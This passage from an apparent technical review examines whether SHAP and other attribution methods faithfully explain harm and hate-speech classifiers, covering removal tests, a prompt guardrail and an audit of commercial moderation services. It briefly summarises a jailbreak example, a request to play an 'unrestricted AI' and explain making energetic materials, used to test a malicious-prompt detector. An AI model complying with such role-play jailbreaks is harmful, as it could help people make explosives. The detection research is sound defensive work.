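Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the SHAP value is +2. The output peaks at x = 1, so any change to x lowers it, though a person who sees the positive SHAP value might expect a higher x to raise the output further.

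The theorem rules out some common inferences. A positive value doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a value of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival results. That conclusion might be true, but the values alone can't establish it.

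A guarantee for every possible model must cover worst cases that real classifiers may not resemble, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they prove that the SHAP value has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 examples from each dataset, they used attributions to predict whether a feature should go up or down to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the right answers by running the networks on slightly altered inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. Integrated Gradients generally did worse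 when the reference had all features set to zero than when it had them all set to their minimum, and there was no way to know this in advance.

None of these tests used text, and the theorem is about features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. The two classifiers for "How do I kill this process?" show that the problem can still occur with such features, since a SHAP value of −1.75 for "process" doesn't determine what the classifier would do without that word.

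People can still learn how a model behaves despite the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would reveal whether a fairly smooth model is sensitive to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. Many questions in moderation take far fewer runs. To find out whether a post would still be blocked without a particular word, a moderator can delete the word and run the classifier once.

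### Exact contributions in linear classifiers

Most of these objections don't hold for a linear classifier, such as a logistic regression. Removing a feature changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever else is in the text. With a reference value of zero, each feature's contribution is exactly its weight times its value. If the features are words, a reader can also see what each contribution refers to.

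More powerful linear classifiers use features that a language model has learned. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained one to detect harmful behaviour by AI agents from a language model's internal activity. Its F1 score averaged 80.7% over six tests, compared with 62.3% for the best existing guard model. Linear classifiers are therefore a realistic option for some kinds of moderation.

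*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses a similar approach to detect malicious prompts. One version of the classifier passes the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B through a sparse autoencoder, which turns it into 131,072 features, most of them inactive for any given prompt. In Fomin's example, a user asks a chatbot to play an unrestricted AI and explain how to make energetic materials. The classifier scores the prompt 0.896 and labels it malicious. The table lists six of the ten largest contributions.

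| Fomin's description of the feature | Weight | Activation | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic roleplay | 9.84 | 1.62 | +15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 17.55 | 0.77 | +13.44 |
| Non-English text or encoding | 1.77 | 6.09 | +10.79 |
| Chemicals or explosives | 3.22 | 0.98 | +3.16 |
| Inappropriate content with minors | 5.97 | 0.38 | +2.29 |
| Garbled characters | 1.92 | 1.18 | +2.27 |

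These contributions are exact apart from rounding, but the list is easy to misread. The ten largest add up to about 59.7, while a score of 0.896 corresponds to log-odds of only 2.15, so the other features and the constant term must together subtract about 57.5. Someone who saw only the top ten would think the evidence was overwhelming, when the positive and negative contributions almost cancelled out.

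The total is so small that removing any one of the ten features would bring the score below the threshold of 0.5. One of the ten is the feature for garbled characters, although the prompt contains none. The prompt is also in plain English and has nothing to do with minors. Either these features respond to something else in the prompt or their descriptions are wrong. Each description summarises the texts that activate the feature most strongly, so it may not explain why the feature is weakly active here.

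The remaining doubt is therefore about what the features mean rather than the arithmetic. The contributions are also exact only for the features. The language model that turns words into features is not linear, so all the earlier objections would apply to a force plot of the words.

A feature's SHAP value depends on the reference it is compared with, which is usually the feature's average rather than zero. If the feature for non-English text had an average activation of 5, its SHAP value would be about 1.9, instead of the 10.79 it has with a reference of zero.

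A feature can also have a clear meaning and still be a poor reason to block a prompt. Fomin's training data came from 18 datasets, several of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A feature that responds to the format of office emails can therefore predict "harmless" without detecting anything about safety. To find such shortcuts, Fomin retrained the classifier with each dataset left out in turn and looked for features that lost at least half their weight. These made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 44% for another language model, Gemma. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off.

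Fomin proposes multiplying each contribution by the share of its weight that remains after this test, to move shortcuts down the list. The adjustment changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98% of 1,000 prompts. The adjusted list may help a developer find more general signs of an attack, but it explains the actual score less accurately because the classifier still used the shortcuts. A user whose prompt was blocked because of its formatting would need to see the original list.

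## How faithful are attributions when tested on harm classifiers?

The contributions in a linear classifier are exact, but most harm classifiers are neural networks, whose SHAP values may not reflect what moved the score. To test this, researchers change the text, run the classifier again and check whether the score moves as the attributions imply. On one hate speech classifier tested this way, removing the words SHAP ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence less than half as much as removing the words picked by a much simpler method.

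### Removing the highlighted words, or keeping only them

Most tests use two scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines both in terms of p, the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the full text.

1. The tester computes the attributions and picks the words with the largest ones, for example the top 10%. These words form the highlight, R.
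2. The tester runs the classifier on the text without R. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence, p(text) − p(text without R).
3. The tester runs the classifier on R alone. Sufficiency is p(text) − p(R).
4. The tester averages both scores over many texts.

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the classifier's score depends on the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly reproduce the score. In the earlier comment with two insults, for example, the log-odds of harm start at −3 and each insult adds 6.

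| Highlight | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmless word | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| One insult | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both insults | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 |

Highlighting one insult gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.05, because the other insult keeps the score high. SHAP correctly gives both insults long bars, so this low result would not be evidence that its attributions are wrong. Highlighting the whole comment would get nearly perfect scores but explain nothing, so testers limit the length of the highlight or average over several lengths.

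Sufficiency can also be negative, which counts as very good. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports negative values for a hate speech model and attributes them to the model being less distracted by context. But that context may be the best reason to leave a post up. Suppose the imaginary classifier gives "How do I kill this process?" a score of 0.12 and an operator blocks it. Without "process", the score rises to 0.73. A highlight that leaves out "process", the word that most favours the user, therefore has a sufficiency of −0.61, which counts as excellent.

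Both scores depend only on which words are in the highlight. Two force plots with the same top three words get the same scores for a three-word highlight, even if the first bar is ten times as long as the second in one plot and the same length in the other.

### Tests with a known answer

A tester can avoid some of these problems by planting a shortcut in the training data. The tester adds a meaningless string to many harmful training comments and no harmless ones, then trains a classifier on the result. If adding the string to a harmless comment flips its label to "harmful", the classifier has learned the shortcut. The string should get a long bar in the comments whose labels it flips, and the tester can count how often this happens.

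Testing with a planted string gives strong evidence, because the tester knows what the classifier relied on without trusting any explanation. But a planted string is unusually easy to find. A method could find it every time and still misrepresent how a classifier handles negation or sarcasm, where meaning depends on several words together.

The opposite test uses training data that contains nothing to learn. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained language models on 20-token sequences, such as random strings of commas and full stops, with randomly assigned labels. No position or token predicted the label, so over many texts the top attribution should have been spread evenly across positions and tokens. For one model, a simple gradient method strongly favoured the start of the text, while Integrated Gradients favoured full stops over commas.

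Kamp and colleagues tested six methods, including SHAP's Partition explainer, on ten training runs of each model. For every method, the patterns differed between runs by more than random choices would explain. Some of the preferences may come from the models, which can learn arbitrary preferences even from random labels. But the methods also gave different results for the same model, so at least some of them added a bias of their own. A moderator who sees a long bar on a full stop can't tell from the plot whether it comes from the classifier or the explanation method.

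### The problem of unnatural texts

The main objection to removal tests also applies to SHAP's masking. Both produce texts that almost nobody writes, such as "How do I … this …?", so a fall in the score may come from the broken sentence instead of the lost evidence. Kamp and colleagues accept that testing explanations on texts unlike the training data can be a problem, but their own top-attribution test avoids it by drawing training and test texts from the same source.

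The easiest remedy for other tests is to add a control. The tester removes the same number of randomly chosen words from the same text and compares the two drops in the classifier's score. Deleting words damages both versions of the text, so the difference between the drops is better evidence than either drop alone. The control is still imperfect, since removing a verb usually damages a sentence more than removing "the".

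Developers can also train the classifier on texts with gaps so that gaps are no longer unusual inputs. The results then apply to the retrained classifier, so they help a platform only if it deploys that version. Muscato and colleagues use a softer form of masking, which weakens each word's internal representation in proportion to its attribution instead of removing the word. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the classifier probably wasn't trained on weakened words either.

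Replacing a word with another real word keeps the sentence natural but changes what the test measures. Replacing "black" with "white" shows whether the classifier treats the two groups differently, so a classifier that reacts strongly to both words would pass.

If the classifier responds oddly to the mask token, this affects both the SHAP values and any test that uses the same token, and the two may agree for that reason alone. A tester should therefore remove words differently from how SHAP did.

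The objection is weaker when the question is whether a post would have stayed up without a certain word. The user could have posted the edited version, so its score matters even if the wording is awkward.

### SHAP on hate speech classifiers

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran both removal tests on reader comments that mention race. The classifiers were BERT, trained to detect hate speech, and Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model prompted to do the same. They masked 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of each comment and averaged the results. The table shows five of the attribution methods they tested. The scores appear to be in percentage points.

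| Method | BERT, comprehensiveness | BERT, sufficiency | Qwen3-4B, comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 5.99 | 2.30 | 11.49 | 17.86 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | −0.90 | 20.05 | 13.73 |
| Integrated Gradients (mean) | 10.68 | −0.36 | 14.21 | 16.12 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 3.20 | 10.34 | 17.20 |
| DecompX | 16.08 | −2.77 | not tested | not tested |

Occlusion simply deletes one word at a time from the full text. Attention uses weights from inside the model, and DecompX traces each word's contribution through the model's layers. Kernel SHAP's main appeal is its theory, but its results for comprehensiveness were middling. It ranked fifth of 15 methods on BERT and eighth on Qwen3-4B.

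Occlusion did better partly because comprehensiveness, the test's metric, measures nearly the same thing that occlusion does. SHAP measures something different, as the example of "kill" and "process" showed, so its ranking can differ without being wrong. Sampling error may also have lowered Kernel SHAP's score. But if someone wants to know which words a post's removal depended on, occlusion answers that question.

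Wang and colleagues also checked the attributions against natural texts. They replaced the words for one group with words for another, measured how much the classifier's confidence changed, and correlated the change with the attribution of the original word. For race on BERT, the correlation was 0.62 for both occlusion and attention but only 0.21 for Kernel SHAP. On Qwen3-4B, it was 0.27 for occlusion and 0.02 for Kernel SHAP.

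Attention therefore did worse than Kernel SHAP when words were masked on BERT and much better when they were swapped. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between the two kinds of result and advise against using faithfulness scores to choose a method for detecting bias. The two tests compare each word with a different alternative. If a classifier reacts equally to "black" and "white", a large attribution for "black" is accurate when the alternative is a mask, but it won't predict the effect of swapping the two words.

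### Overlap with words that people marked

Many papers instead compare attributions with words that people chose, usually from HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three people labeled each post and marked the words that supported their label. This comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because it doesn't test how the classifier responds when those words change.

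In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) ranked each post's words by attribution and measured how close the words people had marked came to the top, with 1 as a perfect score. For the same BERT classifier, SHAP scored 0.43 and Integrated Gradients, which Dhara and Sheth found spreads its attributions more widely, scored 0.52. These scores don't show which method described BERT better, because if BERT relied on words that no person would mark, the more faithful method would get the lower score.

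Changing the classifier can also raise the score without any change to SHAP. When Talukdar and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict the marked words as well as the label, SHAP's score rose from 0.47 to 0.50. They warn against confusing agreement with people's marks with faithfulness. The marks are also an uncertain standard. Muscato and colleagues report an agreement of 0.49 on the words marked in HateXplain, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

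### A guardrail trained to mark words

SHAP appears to lose by the widest margin to LEG, the lightweight explainable guardrail that Islam and Surdeanu built to screen chatbot prompts. LEG has one language model, DeBERTa, with two small classifiers on top. One labels the whole prompt "safe" or "unsafe", and the other labels each word. Developers train both together, so LEG produces the explanation along with the decision in almost no extra time.

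Islam and Surdeanu used GPT-4o-mini to mark the thousands of words they needed to train the word classifier. They asked it why each prompt was safe and, separately, why the same prompt was unsafe, so one of the questions always had a false premise. They kept the answers only if GPT-4o-mini gave the correct label both times, and used only the words that appeared in both answers. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, this left "hack" and "steal personal data". Depending on the dataset, 66% to 86% of the prompts got word labels this way.

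The SHAP baseline computes SHAP values for a separate DeBERTa classifier trained only on the prompt labels. Its cut-off for "unsafe" words is the one that worked best on held-out data. The table gives F1 scores for finding the unsafe words, for the larger version of each model, on test prompts from the same dataset as the training prompts.

| Test set | LIME | SHAP | Word classifier alone | LEG |
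|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 31.7 | 45.9 | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 33.4 | 39.9 | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| ToxicChat | 17.7 | 21.5 | 45.5 | 66.0 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that methods applied after training are less effective. But LEG was trained on GPT-4o-mini's word labels, and the test used more labels of the same kind. SHAP used such labels only to set the cut-off. It also explained a different classifier, which might have relied on other words.

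The "word classifier alone" marks words without deciding whether a prompt is safe, so it has no decision to be faithful to. It still beats SHAP by 24 to 30 points. The gap in the table therefore shows which methods learned to mark words as GPT-4o-mini does, and gives no reason to think that SHAP is less faithful.

One human expert also marked 50 prompts from each test set. The expert's agreement with GPT-4o-mini was moderate, at 0.44 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many disagreements were about where a phrase ends, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone". Against the expert's labels, the larger LEG scored 66.1, 58.4 and 50.4 on the three datasets. The same architecture trained on words that three other language models had agreed on scored 52.1, 40.6 and 26.7, so the source of the training labels made a difference of 14 to 24 points. Islam and Surdeanu report no SHAP result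 against the expert's labels.

A removal test on LEG bears directly on faithfulness. The test masked the words that LEG most confidently marked as unsafe and measured how well LEG still detected unsafe prompts. These are the F1 scores for the larger LEG.

| Words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| One | 66.1 | 83.9 | 70.9 |
| Two | 50.3 | 80.2 | 63.2 |
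| Three | 37.8 | 77.7 | 56.8 |

On AEGIS2.0, the marked words clearly mattered to the decision. On WildGuardMix, masking three of them caused a drop of only about 10 points, so the remaining words must usually have given LEG other evidence that the prompt was unsafe.

Islam and Surdeanu say these results confirm that LEG's explanations are faithful, but that conclusion is too strong without a comparison. They don't report masking random words, so we don't know how much of the fall comes from damaging the prompt. They also don't report masking SHAP's top words. Sharing a language model doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because the prompt classifier never receives the word labels as input. A fair comparison would be to compute SHAP values for LEG's own prompt classifier, then mask SHAP's top three words, LEG's top three and three random words in the same prompts.

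### When the tests disagree

Even among removal tests, which explanation ranks highest can depend on the score used. Muscato and colleagues trained hate speech classifiers on English and Portuguese posts in about ten configurations per language, using words that people had marked to guide the models' attention. They then scored the attention weights as explanations, once by removing whole words and once with soft masking. These are the correlations between the scores across configurations.

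| Scores compared | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, whole words | −0.52 | −0.74 |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, soft masking | −0.67 | −0.90 |
| Comprehensiveness, whole words and soft masking | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Sufficiency, whole words and soft masking | −0.46 | −0.21 |

Muscato and colleagues describe the negative correlations in the first two rows as a trade-off, but this seems to be a misreading. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, so a negative correlation means that configurations that do well on one tend to do well on the other.

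The last two rows compare versions of the same score under two kinds of masking, whole-word removal and soft masking, which should agree. For comprehensiveness, the agreement is weak in English and absent in Portuguese. For sufficiency, the correlation is negative in both languages when it should be positive. With about ten configurations, chance could plausibly explain any correlation weaker than roughly ±0.63, so these figures don't prove that the versions conflict, but they give a company little reason to treat them as interchangeable. For example, on the English posts, one training method had better sufficiency than another with whole words removed (−0.013 against 0.067) but worse sufficiency with soft masking (0.283 against 0.145).

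Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate 40 explanations for faithfulness. The raters saw the post, the predicted label and the highlighted words, and judged whether removing those words would probably change the prediction. For one post about Muslims and extremism, four of the five gave the highest rating, although the highlighted words included "true", "if", "do" and "my" along with the insults. The model may have relied on those words, but the raters couldn't run it to check. Their ratings therefore measure how believable the highlights were, and the raters often disagreed even about that.

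None of these results are about SHAP, which Muscato and colleagues leave to future work. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) also leave it out of *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, but they compare four other methods on English posts from HateXplain and posts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Their highlights contain each text's top-ranked words. The table shows the highlights' overlap with human-marked words (F1) and the fall in confidence after removing the highlights, which is the same measure as comprehensiveness.

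| Method | English, overlap | English, fall | Hinglish, overlap | Hinglish, fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The method closest to people's choices did not cause the largest fall in either language. The size of the fall also depended on how the highlighted words were chosen. When Qureshi and colleagues instead selected every word above a cut-off, the fall for Integrated Gradients in Hinglish doubled from 0.41 to 0.82.

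The table's ranking of methods is less certain than it looks. Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate classifier with each method, so each row describes a different model. They also limited LIME to ten highlighted words but allowed the other methods up to 25, and removing fewer words usually causes a smaller fall.

### Explanations that language models write

A language model can also moderate a post and explain its decision in words. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) adapts the removal test to such explanations. It masks the words the explanation quotes from the post and measures the change in the model's probability that the post is hateful. The score is this change for a "hateful" label and 1 minus the change for a "non-hateful" label. HateXScore averages this score with three other checks: whether the explanation states a conclusion, whether it names a protected group, and whether these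 parts are consistent with each other.

A model can label texts accurately without faithfully quoting the words that influenced its labels. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, Mistral-7B labeled 85% of the texts correctly but scored only 0.16 for faithful quotation, while GPT-4o labeled 92% correctly and scored 0.81. A moderator who trusted Mistral's quotations because its labels were usually right would often be looking at words that made little difference to the label.

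The quotation score has two weaknesses. It does not reflect the direction of the change, so quoting a word that made the post look less hateful counts as much as quoting the insult. An explanation for a "non-hateful" label can also score close to 1 by quoting any unimportant word.

Hu and Lee report that the score agrees with three human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with one another. But the annotators, like Muscato and colleagues' raters, judged from reading alone whether the quoted words influenced the prediction, so their agreement can't confirm that the words did. The masking is better evidence. A company could apply it to the top words of a force plot, though Hu and Lee did not.

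SHAP can also be used to check how a language model describes its own predictions. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, had four language models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tables of financial data. They asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact on the task. They then computed SHAP values for 250 cases per task and checked whether those values rose or fell with the feature. Random guesses would match SHAP 33% of the time.

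| Model | Matches SHAP | Matches SHAP when also asked for a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models based their answers on feature names, for instance by treating anything called "profit" as good news. That is plausible, since the models had to answer before seeing any particular case. It also means the test concerned general expectations, whereas a user who appeals wants the reason for one decision. A mismatch shows only that the two accounts differ, because nobody ran a removal test to see which was more accurate. These are small, older models working on financial tables, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current moderation system.

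Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to choose the five words behind each of its own hate speech predictions, then checked whether its choice of identity words tracked the effect of swapping them. The correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.19 for a simple rule based on gradients and 0.02 for Kernel SHAP on the same model. The SHAP figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two, because the rule and the model's own choices only sort predictions into two groups. Still, a platform can't assume that SHAP will give it better reasons than the ones a chatbot states.

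### From an average to one post

Nearly all of these results are averages, but an appeal concerns a single post. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 posts a score close to 1, and removing SHAP's top three words lowers the score by 0.4 on average. Every score might have fallen by about 0.4, or 400 might have fallen to zero while the other 600 didn't change. For those 600 posts, the longest bars would mark words whose removal made no difference to the score. Appealed posts also probably include more quotations, jokes and reclaimed insults than the collection as a whole, so even a detailed breakdown of the test results might not apply to them.

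A company can run the removal test on the post itself. It could mask each of the top three words separately, mask all three together, keep only those three, and mask 20 random sets of three other words for comparison. Including the original post, this takes 26 model calls, or about a fifth of a second on Islam and Surdeanu's mid-sized classifier. If the score falls below the threshold without the top three words but stays above it in all 20 comparisons, the company has good evidence that the "harmful" label depended on those words. If masking the top three barely changes the score, other words in the post, such as further insults, may be enough to support the label, and the company should mask more words before concluding that the plot is wrong.

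Passing this test would support a statement such as "without these words, the system would not have flagged your post", but it would not confirm the length of each bar, which depends on how the classifier scores thousands of other partial versions of the post.

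## What can SHAP reveal about a moderation system's errors?

The strongest case for SHAP is as a tool to help developers and auditors find out which kinds of post a system gets wrong. They need averages across many posts for this, although an average can't settle one user's appeal. An auditor can take thousands of posts that people have already labeled, compute SHAP values for the ones the system got wrong, and look for words that repeatedly have large positive or negative values.

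### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP this way in their audit of services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, plus Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit. They ran the tests between March and August 2024, using texts from four datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. The table gives the error rates for two of the datasets, ToxiGen and HateXplain. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements, and its hateful ones usually avoid slurs, while HateXplain's posts are more explicit.

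| Service | ToxiGen, harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen, hateful texts missed | HateXplain, harmless texts flagged | HateXplain, hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

OpenAI's figure of 33.2% is probably a mistake, because its reported accuracy of 70.3% on ToxiGen implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

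Hartmann and colleagues then looked for the causes of these errors in four steps.

1. They collected the texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain that each service had mislabeled.
2. They computed SHAP values by replacing words with a mask token and querying the service again, which took over a million queries.
3. They grouped similar words, such as "woman" and "female", and averaged the SHAP values in each group. This gave a ranking of words for each service, with separate rankings for false positives and false negatives.
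4. Two of them read a random 5% of the errors alongside the SHAP plots and assigned each error to a category. This sample contained 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives.

Group names ranked high among the words in false positives. For OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, the top five words were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google's, 26 of the top 50 were identity words. The rankings also included words that merely tend to occur near such names, such as "israeli", "mohammed" and "mentally". In false negatives, pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" often lowered the score.

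The table shows some of the categories from the hand-coding, as a share of each service's errors.

| Category | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | | | |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Slur or swearing without hate | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
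| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| **False negatives** | | | | | |
| Implicit hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |
| Unusual name for a group | 15% | 8% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| Positive words | 4% | 9% | 8% | 6% | 8% |

Counter-speech means replies that criticise hate, often by quoting it. Implicit hate includes statements with no slur or group name, such as one in ToxiGen that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. The table shows that the services flag harmless posts that contain group names or slurs and miss hateful posts that don't, which suggests that they rely heavily on these words.

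A developer could act on this, for instance by adding harmless sentences about gay people to the training data. But the percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often each kind of post gets flagged. Counter-speech makes up only 6% to 9% of the false positives, which could mean that the services handle it well or that the datasets contain little of it. To tell which, someone would also have to count the counter-speech that the services correctly passed.

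The hand-coding isn't independent evidence for the SHAP results either, because the coders used the plots to guide it. If a sentence was neutral and only the group's name was red in the plot, they coded it as a neutral mention. Two coders independently coded a tenth of the sample. Excluding texts that either marked "unsure", their agreement was 0.61 for false positives and 0.59 for false negatives, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one coder coded each text in the final 70% of the sample. The coders also disputed some of the dataset's labels, judging 2% to 13% of each service's false positives hateful and 7% to 12% of its false negatives harmless.

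The masking may also have added some distortion, because these services accept plain text and may have processed the mask token as a strange word instead of a gap.

### Swapping one group for another

Hartmann and colleagues also ran a simpler test without SHAP. They replaced a word for a minority group with a word for the corresponding majority group and compared the scores. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. They used 34 such word pairs in 25,738 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts.

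Every service gave higher scores to sentences about LGBTQIA+ people than to the same sentences about straight people. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. Words for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than words for white people, which may help explain why services miss hate against Latino people. The differences were generally larger in harmless sentences, since hateful ones already score near the maximum.

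Swapping an identity word and comparing the two scores gives stronger evidence than SHAP that the scores depend on identity words. Only one word or short phrase changes, so any difference in score must come from the swap, and both sentences are usually ones that a person could write. The result doesn't depend on which masked texts the software sampled or on anyone's judgment of whether the text is hateful.

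The swap test also covers texts that the services labeled correctly, whereas the SHAP analysis covered only errors. Suppose 1,000 harmless posts contain the word "gay" and a service flags 20 of them. If the word's SHAP value averages 0.4 in those 20 posts and 0.02 in the other 980, its average across all 1,000 is less than 0.03. An auditor who saw only the errors would be right about what went wrong in them but greatly overestimate how much the service usually relies on the word.

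The two tests seem to give conflicting results for Google's service. It flagged so many harmless texts about Muslims that Hartmann and colleagues expected swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" to make a large difference, but it made little. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may be responsible, although "Islam" was on their list of words to swap.

A likelier explanation is that Google's service reacts to religion in general. As in the earlier example of "black" and "white", "Muslim" could then get a long bar even though swapping it for "Christian" changes little. The SHAP rankings support this, because the top five words in Google's false positives include "mormon" and "hindu" on ToxiGen and "christians" on HateXplain. The service also scores religion and belief as a category. So although a changed score after a swap shows that the score depends on the word, an unchanged score doesn't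 rule that out. Comparing "Being Muslim is fun" with "Being tall is fun" would help show whether the service reacts to religion.

Swapping can also produce nonsense in HateXplain posts, such as a complaint that "the christian world" is attacking Christians, and it tests only the words someone thought to list. SHAP's main advantage is that it can suggest words nobody listed, such as "mentally" or "lucky", which an auditor can then test by swapping.

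These results describe the services as they were in 2024, and two of the five are closing. Perspective API will stay active only until December 31, 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers customers no direct help with moving elsewhere. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, just before the audit began, and will retire it on March 15, 2027. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, rates sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content at several levels of severity and works in multiple languages, whereas the old classifiers gave yes-or-no labels for English only. Because the two services differ so much, an auditor would have to repeat the tests before drawing any conclusions about the new one.

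### How closely do attributions track the swap test?

For each comment, Wang and colleagues compared the largest attribution given to an identity word, positive or negative, with the effect of a swap. Kernel SHAP tracked these effects much less closely than occlusion did.

Part of the reason may be that Kernel SHAP made too few model calls. Occlusion needs about one call per token and took 0.33 seconds per comment, while Kernel SHAP took only 0.14 seconds. Kernel SHAP therefore probably tested fewer partial texts than the comment had tokens, whereas the SHAP library's default is more than 2,000. A longer run might do better, but it would still compare each word with a mask.

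Faithfulness scores don't show which method to use instead. The clearest case is occlusion with signed scores and with absolute values, shown here for race on BERT, with DecompX for comparison.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Correlation with swap test |
|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 |

| Occlusion, minus signs removed | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The two versions of occlusion differ only in whether the scores keep their signs. Without the signs, words that count strongly against the label rank alongside words that support it. Masking the top words then pushes the confidence both up and down, so comprehensiveness drops sharply. The correlation with the swap test rises slightly, because that test measures only how far the confidence moves. Wang and colleagues also point out that faithfulness tests cover every word in the comment, while their bias test covers only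 identity words. A method can therefore be accurate about insults but wrong about an identity word such as "black".

They also tried using attributions to pick the fairest of several models, including seven versions of BERT and four prompts for Qwen3-4B. They ranked the models by the average size of the attributions for identity words on a few hundred comments. No attribution method consistently did as well as simply running the swap test on the same comments, which ranked the Qwen3-4B prompts perfectly. So if the bars for "black" and "Muslim" get shorter after a company retrains its classifier, that isn't good evidence that the new version is fairer.

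Attributions were more useful during training. When Wang and colleagues penalised models for giving large attributions to identity words, the gaps between groups in missed toxic comments shrank considerably. But training a model with an explanation method can make that method less useful for later audits. Attention became much worse at detecting bias in the retrained models, especially those trained to reduce attention to identity words, while occlusion remained effective. An auditor should therefore avoid using the same explanation method that the developer used in training.

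### Diagnoses based on a few errors

Many papers that use SHAP to diagnose errors look at only a few examples. Dhara and Sheth examined a few confident predictions from their Civil Comments classifier, which was wrong about 118 of the 314 comments it flagged as toxic, and compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients. They report that SHAP concentrates on a few explicit words, while Integrated Gradients spreads its attributions more widely. For one harmless comment that the classifier passed with 99.7% confidence, the top words under Integrated Gradients included "away", "war", "to" and "http".

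They conclude that many false positives come from overreacting to single insulting or political words, while the false negatives tend to involve indirect insults. This is plausible and fits the audit of commercial services. But they show a SHAP plot for only one of the 118 false positives. They also never compare the two methods' values on the same comment, so some of the contrast between the methods could come from the choice of comments.

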